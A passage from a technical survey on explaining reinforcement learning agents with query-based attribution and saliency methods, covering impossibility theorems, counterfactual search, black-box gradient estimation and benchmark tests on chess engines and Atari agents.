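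*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applied behaviour explanations of this kind to Atari agents. It recorded 1,000 episodes per game and used a network to compress each set of four frames into 16 numbers, which served as the features. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, and every feature's score was close to zero. These scores are correct by SVERL's definition, since no feature helps to predict what such an agent will do, but they don't explain why the agent got stuck.

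### What an attribution cannot tell its user

The guards' identical scores are an example of a more general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.

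Suppose a driving agent's only input is its speed, now 50 km/h, and the baseline is 0. The Q-value of braking is 3 at 50 km/h and 1 at 0. A complete method must give speed a score of 2, because speed is the only feature. But the score is 2 whether the Q-value rises or falls between 45 and 55 km/h, so the user can't learn from it how driving slightly faster would change the Q-value.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that adding more features doesn't help. Their theorem covers any rule that uses only a feature's scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to that feature near the current input, such as "rises" and "falls". The rule's success rate on the hardest model that rises and its success rate on the hardest model that falls can't add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

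The theorem requires that the baseline include values of the feature outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models include functions that follow either description inside the range and vary freely outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The proof uses the freedom outside the range to show that changing a model there can produce any score, whatever the model does near the input.

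These are worst cases, and trained networks might be easier to explain. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method's explanations to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

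The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That's not quite right, because SHAP satisfies both properties.

The theorem also doesn't apply to several methods in this field. Single-removal scores and SARFA are exempt because they aren't complete, though this doesn't show that they are reliable. The theorem also assumes a continuous range of values, whereas chess pieces are either present or absent, but the two guards example shows the same failure without a continuous range. Conditional replacement breaks linearity when features are correlated. For example, the distance on the road signs gets credit even if the car's decision depends only on the arrow. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to SVERL in such cases.

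Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a concrete question and querying the model to answer it directly. For example, to test whether a model depends on a feature, one can submit random values of that feature within the relevant range and check whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, the feature varies by up to 0.05, and the goal is to detect an output change of 0.01. By their formula, five queries detect it at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

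An explainer that can only query a Q-function can't establish a limit on how fast the output can change, because the function could always have a narrow spike between two of the submitted values, so the limit has to come from another source.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips the action

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches exhaustively for the smallest change to a state that would make the agent act differently. The user first divides the state into variables, such as a taxi's row, its column and its passenger's location. Changing a number by 1 counts as one step, and so does replacing one category with another. The search queries the agent on every state one step from the original, then continues outwards from those in which the agent still takes the same action.

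This search finds the *robustness region*, which is the connected set of states around the original in which the action stays the same, and the *minimal counterfactuals*, which are the nearest states in which it changes. Because the search goes through states in order of distance, it can't miss a closer counterfactual. It only compares actions, so it works for agents without a Q-function, including the PPO agent that Elashkin and Grumberg tested in a small grid world.

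The search also distinguishes the two guard positions that have the same Shapley values. Suppose the best alternative move is worth 3 whether or not the guards are removed. If the engine's original move needs only one guard, the engine changes its move only when both are removed, so the nearest counterfactual is two removals away. If the original move needs both guards, removing either one changes the engine's move, so there are two counterfactuals one removal away.

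Elashkin and Grumberg ran STACHE on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger, using a DQN agent at three stages of training. They chose one state in which the cab should pick up its passenger and one in which it should drive south:

| Stage of training | Pick-up state: action and region size | Driving state: action and region size |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Drives into a wall; 9 states | – |
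| Halfway | Picks up; 3 states | Drives north, the wrong way; 1 state |
| Fully trained | Picks up; 3 states | Drives south; 125 states |

In the pick-up state, the trained agent's region contains only states that differ only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether the passenger can get in. Moving the cab by one cell, or the passenger to another stop, changes the agent's action. Elashkin and Grumberg take this small region as a sign of precision, but the half-trained agent's region of one state as a sign of confusion. Users can't tell precision from confusion by the region's size alone, so they have to know what a good driver would do.

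The number of queries depends on how far away the nearest change is. A shortened version of the search stops once it has checked every state at that distance. For removals from a board with 20 removable pieces, it takes at most 211 queries if the nearest change is two removals away, 1,351 if it is three and 21,700 if it is five. Searching over raw pixels would take far more queries, and Elashkin and Grumberg note that changes to individual pixels may not mean much to a person.

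Ignoring the Q-values also has a drawback. Taxi has many states in which two routes are equally short, and a trivial change can switch the agent from one to the other. STACHE reports such a change in the same way as one that makes the agent drop its passenger at the wrong stop. The margins between the Q-values would distinguish the two cases.

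## Can gradient-based maps be recovered from queries alone?

Every saliency map so far has come from changing a feature noticeably and querying the agent again. The other main family of saliency methods uses gradients, which an explainer normally gets from inside the network. But an explainer with Q-only access can often estimate a gradient by querying two nearly identical inputs and comparing the outputs.

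A gradient map scores each input by the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to that input. Suppose Q(s2, up) falls steadily from 0.88 to 0.729 as the brightness of the corridor's wall lamp rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.729 up to full brightness. The slope is −0.302 in the lower half of the range and 0 in the upper half. If the lamp is fully lit, the gradient map gives it a score of zero, although switching it off would raise the Q-value by 0.151.

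Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed *integrated gradients* to cope with flat regions like this one. The explainer picks a baseline input b, often a black image, and moves in a straight line from b to the real input x, averaging the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂Q/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1

With a dark lamp as the baseline, the average slope is −0.151, so the lamp's score is 1 × −0.151 = −0.151. The scores should sum to the output at x minus the output at b, so if only one input differs from the baseline, its score equals the plain difference that Iyer and colleagues use. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value.

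An input that already has its baseline value always scores zero, because the first factor is zero. With a black baseline, a dark lamp scores zero, and so do the empty black areas of a Breakout frame. SARFA has the same problem with empty squares in chess.

### Maps that depend only on the function

Sundararajan and colleagues call a method *implementation invariant* if it gives the same map for any two networks that return the same output for every input. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP has it too, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Such a map depends only on the function, and each query gives the function's value at one point, so an explainer with enough queries can in principle reproduce the map without seeing the network.

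Other methods depend on the wiring. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both start from the output and pass credit back through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with two small networks, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero:

f = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))

g = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

The inner parts of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. LRP also gives different scores for the two. An explainer cannot tell from any number of queries which network it is querying, so it cannot in general recover DeepLIFT or LRP maps. There are special cases. For example, Sarpong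 and Commey note that one version of LRP matches the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without constant terms.

Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights different parts of its input, also depend on the network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an input can affect the output by routes other than attention, such as through the memory in a recurrent network.

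They consider dependence on the wiring a defect, because training can settle on f or g for reasons unrelated to the task. This argument is convincing if the goal is to explain the Q-function, but less so if the goal is to explain how the network computes its output, since f and g compute it differently.

### Finite differences

The simplest way to estimate a slope is to raise one input by a small step σ, query again, and divide the change in the output by σ. For the six-pixel corridor agent, this takes seven queries, one for the original state and one for each pixel.

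A DQN agent for Atari usually receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so estimating one gradient takes 28,225 queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take four weeks. Each query returns the Q-values of all actions, so the same queries provide a map for every action. Moving each number both up and down from its original value is more accurate but takes 56,448 queries. Integrated gradients needs a gradient at each sampled point between the baseline and the input, which takes about 560,000 queries for 20 points and 8.5 million for 300. With access to the network's gradients, the same map takes 20 to 300 forward and backward passes.

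Finite differences require negligible computation when a model has few inputs. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies them to a classifier that detects malicious circuits in computer chips using five features. Each explanation takes five extra evaluations and 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP.

Choosing the step is harder if the outputs contain errors, for example from rounding. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give bounds that imply an error for each slope of at most

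Lσ/2 + 2ε/σ

where ε is the largest error in an output and L limits how quickly the slope itself can change. A large step misses the curve of the function, and a small step magnifies the rounding. The best choice is σ = 2√(ε/L), which leaves an error of up to 2√(Lε).

Suppose L is 1 and an interface rounds Q-values to two decimals, so ε is 0.005. The best step is then about 0.14, or 36 of the 255 grey levels of a pixel, and the estimated slope can still be wrong by 0.14. The true slope for a single pixel among 28,224 may well be smaller than that. A step of 0.001 would be far worse. If the true slope is 2, the output changes by 0.002, which rounding turns into either 0 or 0.01, so the estimated slope is either 0 or 10.

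### Changing every input at once

An explainer can also add random noise to all the inputs together, query the result, and multiply the change in the output by the noise that each input received. Averaging over many queries gives an estimate of every slope:

slopeᵢ ≈ average of [Q(x + σu) − Q(x)] × uᵢ / σ

Here u is a list of random numbers, one per input, usually drawn from a bell curve. To see why it works, take a function with slopes of 3 and 1, and let coin flips decide whether each input goes up or down by one step:

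| Noise in x₁ and x₂ | Change in output, in steps | Change × noise |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 4 | 4, 4 |
| +1, −1 | 2 | 2, −2 |
| −1, +1 | −2 | 2, −2 |
| −1, −1 | −4 | 4, 4 |
| *Average* | | *3, 1* |

No single row gives the right slopes, because each input's result includes the other input's effect. Those effects cancel on average, but with thousands of inputs, it takes many queries for them to cancel.

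For a linear function with n inputs and N random samples, the variance formula of Berahas and colleagues gives a typical error of √((n + 1)/N) times the length of the gradient. In their experiment with 32 inputs and 128 samples, the error was below half the gradient's length only about half the time, as the formula predicts. The same accuracy for an Atari input would take about 113,000 queries, four times as many as finite differences need for the whole gradient. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random sampling has no advantage in standard optimisation.

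Random sampling can still be useful when the query budget is small. With 5,000 queries, finite differences cover fewer than a fifth of the 28,224 Atari inputs and leave the rest of the map blank, while random sampling covers them all. Its total error would be about 2.4 times the gradient's length, but spread over all the inputs. If 50 inputs account for the whole gradient in equal parts, each one's slope is about ten times the typical error per input, so they stand out clearly. If 5,000 inputs share it, their slopes are about as large as the error and the map is mostly noise.

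Berahas and colleagues show that random sampling gives, on average, the gradient of a smoothed version of Q rather than of Q itself. The smoothed function's value at each point is the mean of Q over noisy copies of that point. Random sampling is therefore closely related to SmoothGrad. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same map on average if they use the same noise. SmoothGrad needs gradients, but C-LIME needs only queries because it fits a linear model to the outputs for noisy copies.

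C-LIME's guarantee for the number of samples contains an extra factor, equal to the number of inputs, that SmoothGrad's does not. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than their guarantees require, but SmoothGrad still converged faster.

The smoothing also addresses an objection from Puri and colleagues, who point out that gradient methods depend on the function's shape very close to a few points, so imperceptible noise can change the map. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the smoothed map can change between neighbouring inputs. Doubling the width of the smoothing noise halves that limit, but the map then describes the Q-function less precisely at the state being explained.

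### Integrated gradients from 5,000 queries

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) combines random sampling with integrated gradients in a method called GEEX. For each query, GEEX picks a random point on the line from the baseline to the input and adds random noise to it. It multiplies the output by the noise, scaled as in the formula above, averages over all queries, and multiplies each feature's result by that feature's difference from the baseline. Because each query uses a different point, GEEX doesn't have to divide its queries between sampling more points and estimating the gradient more accurately at each one. It can also reuse the same noise patterns for every input.

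Cai and Wunder prove that, with enough queries, GEEX is implementation invariant and linear, gives a score of zero to any input the function ignores, and gives a non-zero score to an input if changing only that input from its baseline value changes the output. They also prove that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

The last claim needs a qualification, because its proof treats the gradient estimate as unbiased. With noise of a fixed width, the scores instead add up to the change in a smoothed version of the function. For example, if a function equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1, moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. With noise of standard deviation 1.0, which Cai and Wunder use for their smaller images, GEEX's score approaches 0.68 rather than 1 as the number of queries grows. With 0.3, their setting for larger images, it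 approaches 0.88.

GEEX was tested by deleting pixels in order of score, highest first, and measuring the average fraction of the classifier's confidence lost. Higher numbers are better. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST small images of clothes, and ImageNet large colour photographs. The first three columns replace deleted pixels with their baseline values, which are black for the small images and a blurred copy for ImageNet. The last column replaces them with random values.

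| Method | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet, blurred | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
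| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX did better than the other query-based methods in every test. On the small images it scored slightly higher than true integrated gradients, which Cai and Wunder attribute to its denser sampling of the line. A gap of 0.004 on MNIST is not much evidence for this explanation. On ImageNet GEEX scored lower than integrated gradients, but the gap narrowed as they raised the number of queries.

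The two ImageNet columns also help separate problems with the gradients themselves from errors in estimating them. With blurred replacement, both SmoothGrad and the estimated gradient do worse than a random order, so access to true gradients doesn't help. Cai and Wunder attribute this to flat regions. With random replacement, SmoothGrad does much better than a random order while the estimated gradient does slightly worse, so estimation error is probably the cause. An ImageNet input has 268,203 numbers, and 5,000 queries are very few for estimating that many slopes.

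These are all image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. An Atari input is between MNIST (784 numbers) and ImageNet (268,203) in size, so GEEX might work reasonably well on it with more queries. But GEEX queries the model with noisy mixtures of a frame and a baseline, which no game produces, and Q-values can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. Finite differences with a small step use inputs much closer to real frames.

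An explainer also has to choose which output to explain, and the gap between the Q-values of â and the next-best action works better than Q(s, â) or the advantage of â. The gradient of Q(s, â) mixes the state value with the advantage, just as the plain difference does. For a greedy agent, the advantage of â is 0 in s and stays 0 under any change too small to alter the choice, so its gradient is 0 unless two actions are tied. Adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values doesn't change the gap, and the gap's gradient is the difference between the two actions' gradients, which come from the same queries.

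### Programs without slopes

Some functions have no useful gradient. The chip classifier, for example, is an XGBoost model, which combines decision trees. Its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The finite-difference scores therefore show only which thresholds lie within one step of the input, and a different step size could change the ranking.

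Random sampling works better with jumps because the smoothed function has a nonzero slope near them. Suppose an output jumps from 0 to 1 when an input reaches 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed slope is about 4 at the jump and 0.5 at a distance of 0.2. SmoothGrad would give 0 in both places because every gradient it averages is zero. The equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore holds only for functions without jumps.

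Chess poses a more basic problem. Stockfish accepts only complete positions, so an explainer can't submit the small changes that all these estimates require. A chess network does have gradients, because it receives each piece as a 0 or a 1 and would also accept 0.99, but Puri and colleagues' objection to fractions of a piece applies here.

The earlier two-guard example supports their argument. If a move is worth 5 with both guards and 1 otherwise, a network might compute its value as 1 + 4x₁x₂ or as 1 + 4x₁²x₂, where each x is 1 if that guard is on the board and 0 otherwise. The two formulas agree on all four possible boards. Starting from a board without guards, integrated gradients gives each guard a score of 2 under the first formula, but gives the first guard 2.67 and the second 1.33 under the second formula. The difference comes entirely from boards with fractions of a guard. Implementation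 invariance doesn't rule out this difference, because the formulas are different functions once fractions are allowed.

The explainer can get around this by treating 0.99 as the probability that the knight is on the board, rather than as a fraction of a knight, and estimating the average Q-value from queries on ordinary boards with and without it. If guards 1 and 2 are present with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the move's average value is 1 + 4p₁p₂, whichever formula the network uses. Raising both probabilities together from 0 to 1 and adding up the slope with respect to each guard's probability gives each guard a score of 2, which is its Shapley value. Game theorists have long known that this works for any number of players.

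*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025), the successor to GEEX, also moves the calculation from the input to a substitute space, so it works with any type of input. Cai et al. report that it produces unbiased estimates of Shapley values and uses queries more efficiently than the usual sampling methods.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ, so estimating the first does not necessarily recover the second. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

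Noisy queries are a problem for images because they look unnatural. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim et al., 2025) estimates gradients from outputs alone and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the results close to realistic images. This requires more than Q-only access, as does filling in removed features with a generative model.

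## How well do saliency maps made from queries hold up in tests?

Most tests of saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents date from 2018 to 2022 and used chess engines or Atari networks that are small by today's standards. Some measured whether a map helps people or matches what they consider important. Others measured its *fidelity*, meaning how well it matches what drives the agent's output. A map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

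### Chess players and chess experts

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly strong club level. For each puzzle, a player saw the position either alone or with a saliency map for Stockfish's move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
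| Formula of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, but fewer with either of the other maps. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were "marginally better" than none because they highlight few pieces. Their table contradicts this, since players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. They also write in the introduction that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% over existing approaches, but no comparison in the table gives those figures. Compared with no map, SARFA's maps raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and reduced time by 14%.

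If each version appeared equally often, each received about 150 answers. SARFA's lead over no map would be almost three standard errors if those answers were independent, but answers from the same player or about the same puzzle aren't, and the paper gives no margins of error. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

This experiment tests how useful the map is as a hint. A map that highlights the two or three pieces in a winning tactic narrows a player's search, but a coach who knew nothing about Stockfish would help just as much by circling the same pieces.

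For a second test, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles that each had one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that were important for playing it, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's maps reached an AUC of 0.92, higher than both older formulas. The AUC is roughly the chance that a piece the experts marked gets a higher score than one they didn't, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect map would get 1.

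"Explain Your Move" repeated the test after removing one piece from each position. The AUC was still 0.92, both when the piece was a random one that the experts had left unmarked and when it was one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but an average over 100 puzzles can stay the same while individual maps change.

### Why agreement with people isn't fidelity

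Huber and colleagues object that the expert test compares the maps with human reasoning rather than the agent's. The experts marked what matters for the correct move without information about how Stockfish found it.

Suppose a chess network plays a winning bishop move for a bad reason. In its training games, such moves happened to work whenever White had a pawn on h3, so its choice came to depend on that pawn. A faithful map would highlight the pawn and score lower for it, because no expert would choose that pawn. A map that highlighted the pieces in the tactic, regardless of what the network used, would get a perfect score. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle are a real example, since their maps looked just as a person would expect.

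Researchers who work with image classifiers have the same difficulty. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations show where an object is, but nobody can annotate the evidence a model used. If a classifier relies on the surroundings, a test against those annotations will give a faithful map a low score. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) makes the same point about tumour scans, where a map that overlaps better with the tumour doesn't establish that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

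Comparisons of this kind are still common for agents. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents by how accurately their saliency maps cover the task-relevant pixels in altered images. Its own agent had an F1 score of 0.566, where 1 is perfect, and the next best had 0.463. The comparison doesn't test whether the maps are faithful, and unless they are, the scores aren't evidence that the agent attends to those pixels.

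### Randomising the network

In 2021, Huber and colleagues published what they describe as the first computational benchmark of fidelity for different saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents, and they revised it in 2022. They trained DQN agents on four Atari games and computed maps for 1,000 states from each. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The benchmark covers Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the policy formula of Greydanus and colleagues applied to Q-values. It includes three versions of LIME, which divide the frame into patches differently.

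The first test is a randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer backwards, and makes a new map after each step. If the original map reflected what the network had learned, the new maps should look very different.

Most of the methods passed. The exception was the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the decision most directly. Huber and colleagues then changed one part of that method at a time. Covering circles in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

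The original formula seems to measure how much all the outputs change overall. For example, suppose removing feature 1 changes one unit in the last hidden layer by 3, and removing feature 2 changes another unit by 1. The output layer has four actions, and its random weights are all either +1 or −1. Removing feature 1 then moves every Q-value up or down by 3, and removing feature 2 moves every Q-value up or down by 1. The original formula takes half the sum of the squared changes, so it gives scores of ½ × 4 × 9 = 18 and ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, whatever the signs of the weights. The score for the chosen action alone is 3 or −3 for feature 1 and 1 or −1 for feature 2, so either feature can rank first, depending on the random weights.

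LIME seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the way LIME divides a frame into patches. A given frame gets the same patches whichever network LIME explains, so the borders between them always appear in the same places.

The check can expose a method that doesn't work at all, but passing it doesn't show that a map ranks the features well, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank them badly. An explainer that can only query the Q-function can't run the check, because it requires overwriting the weights.

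### Uncovering a frame piece by piece

The benchmark's other test, the *insertion metric*, needs only queries. The tester starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map scores highest. After each step, the tester queries the agent and records its output for the original action. If the highest-scoring pixels matter most, the output should rise quickly and the area under the curve should be large. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion version, which covers the highest-scoring pixels first, because they considered it too similar to how these maps are made.

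They ran the test with frames covered in black and with frames covered in random noise. They also measured two outputs, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action. The first was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its Q-value in the full frame. The second was an estimate of the advantage, calculated as the chosen action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

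The table gives the best method in each case, with the score of random maps in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Greydanus formula 0.38 (0.40) |
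| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

With black frames, SARFA was best at finding the pixels behind the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME did best on three of the four measures. The scores also varied more from state to state in Breakout than in the other games. For example, LIME's score of 7.48 had a standard deviation of 9.6.

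The results for the advantage were poor when the frame was noise. The methods beat random maps in 27 of 28 combinations of method and game when the frame was black, but in only 7 when it was noise (counting LIME's three versions as separate methods). SARFA beat random maps in all four games with black frames but lost to them in all four with noise, scoring −0.74 on Ms. Pac-Man against −0.22 for random maps.

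In Frostbite and Space Invaders, every method failed on this measure because none beat random maps. Random maps led by only 0.02, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, so it is fairer to call these results ties than losses.

### The perturbation decides the result

SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity both used black patches to make their maps in these tests. Huber and colleagues then changed only the perturbation, to blur for SARFA and grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity. On Ms. Pac-Man this almost reversed the results:

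| Map | Output measured | Frame covered in black | Frame covered in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA, black patches | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A map made with black patches ranks pixels by what happens when they turn black. The black version of the test measures nearly the same thing, which partly explains the map's high score there. Blur was meant to avoid dependence on a particular colour, but maps made with it did well only in the noise test.

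Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can answer the general question of which part of the input mattered most. Each answers a narrower question. The background of Ms. Pac-Man is black, so a black patch effectively deletes whatever it covers. With black patches, SARFA therefore shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity shows which mattered for the agent's evaluation of the state. Anyone asking either question can use these maps with some confidence, at least for agents like those in the benchmark.

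Q-value scores can exceed 1, even though the curve always ends at 1 because the last step restores the full frame. An average score of 3.08 means that the Q-values of the partly covered frames averaged about three times that of the full frame. Some of the excess may come from the network overestimating unfamiliar frames, but scores above 1 can also occur when every estimate is accurate.

Two saliency maps can both describe a Q-function correctly yet score very differently in a test that uncovers objects in order of saliency and averages the resulting Q-values, each divided by the full frame's Q-value. Suppose a fully covered Ms. Pac-Man frame has a Q-value of 10. Uncovering the food adds 10 and uncovering the ghosts subtracts 15, so the full frame has a Q-value of 5. The difference formula of Iyer and colleagues gives the food 10 and the ghosts −15, so the test uncovers the food first. The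 Q-value rises to 20 and then falls to 5. Dividing by 5 gives 4 and 1, for a score of 2.5. A squared formula ranks the ghosts first because they have the larger effect. The Q-value then falls to −5 and rises to 5. Dividing by 5 gives −1 and 1, for a score of 0.

Methods that distinguish helpful features from harmful ones score better on the insertion metric. This may partly explain why the formula of Greydanus and colleagues did little better than random maps on Ms. Pac-Man, scoring 0.66 against their 0.53 for the Q-value on black frames.

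The preprint's appendix defines SARFA's relevance term K differently from the original formula, but this probably didn't affect these results, because the July 2022 journal version has the original formula.

### Run times and tuning

Every method has settings, such as patch size, which researchers often adjust by hand until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten Ms. Pac-Man states and ranked them by insertion score. For the main comparison, they allowed only settings that produced each map within three seconds on their graphics card.

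In the table, the tuning score combines all four versions of the insertion test. It is safest to compare scores only within a row.

| Method | Best tuning score at any speed | Best tuning score within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 6.76 (10.9 s) | 2.33 (2.8 s) |
| SARFA | 7.03 (12.1 s) | 1.46 (3.0 s) |
| Greydanus formula | 3.08 (5.8 s) | 0.94 (2.6 s) |
| RISE | 3.21 (5.1 s) | 2.66 (1.5 s) |
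| LIME, Quickshift patches | 6.24 (11.4 s) | 4.23 (2.8 s) |
| LIME, SLIC patches | 3.99 (3.1 s) | 3.86 (2.1 s) |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb patches | 4.35 (10.7 s) | 2.55 (1.7 s) |

The slowest setting of all, with Felzenszwalb patches, took 33.6 seconds.

The time limit restricts how many queries Occlusion Sensitivity can make. Covering an 84-by-84 frame one pixel at a time takes 7,056 queries, at about 1.6 milliseconds each. Using two-by-two patches takes only 1,764 queries, which fits within three seconds. SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity lost most of their tuning score under the time limit, while RISE and LIME with SLIC patches lost little. The main results therefore compare the methods under a short time limit, and the ranking might change if each explanation could take ten seconds.

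Tuning on the insertion metric, which also decides the final comparison, is another weakness because it favours settings that suit that metric, whatever its faults. However, the final comparison used far more states and three other games.

### Claims that people base on the maps

A faithful map can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. In 2019, Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers draw conclusions from these maps. They searched 90 papers that cited saliency methods for agents and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used a map as evidence. All 46 were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the highlighted areas, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

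Some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could refute a claim about "misunderstanding".

The three claims that came with evidence each described a weakness in an agent, and the evidence supported all three. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, the agent passed it by. In Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left after the researchers turned the enemy formation upside down. In Seaquest, generated images suggested that an agent ignored its oxygen supply, and further games showed that suffocation was its main cause of death.

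Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own, formed by watching saliency maps during play. Their agents were trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, so the maps came from a policy network's outputs, not from a learned Q-function. They also needed a simulator that reimplemented the games so they could move any object and draw a proper frame.

**Tunnels in Breakout.** Players of Breakout often dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind the wall. The maps highlighted a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole wall sideways. The highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

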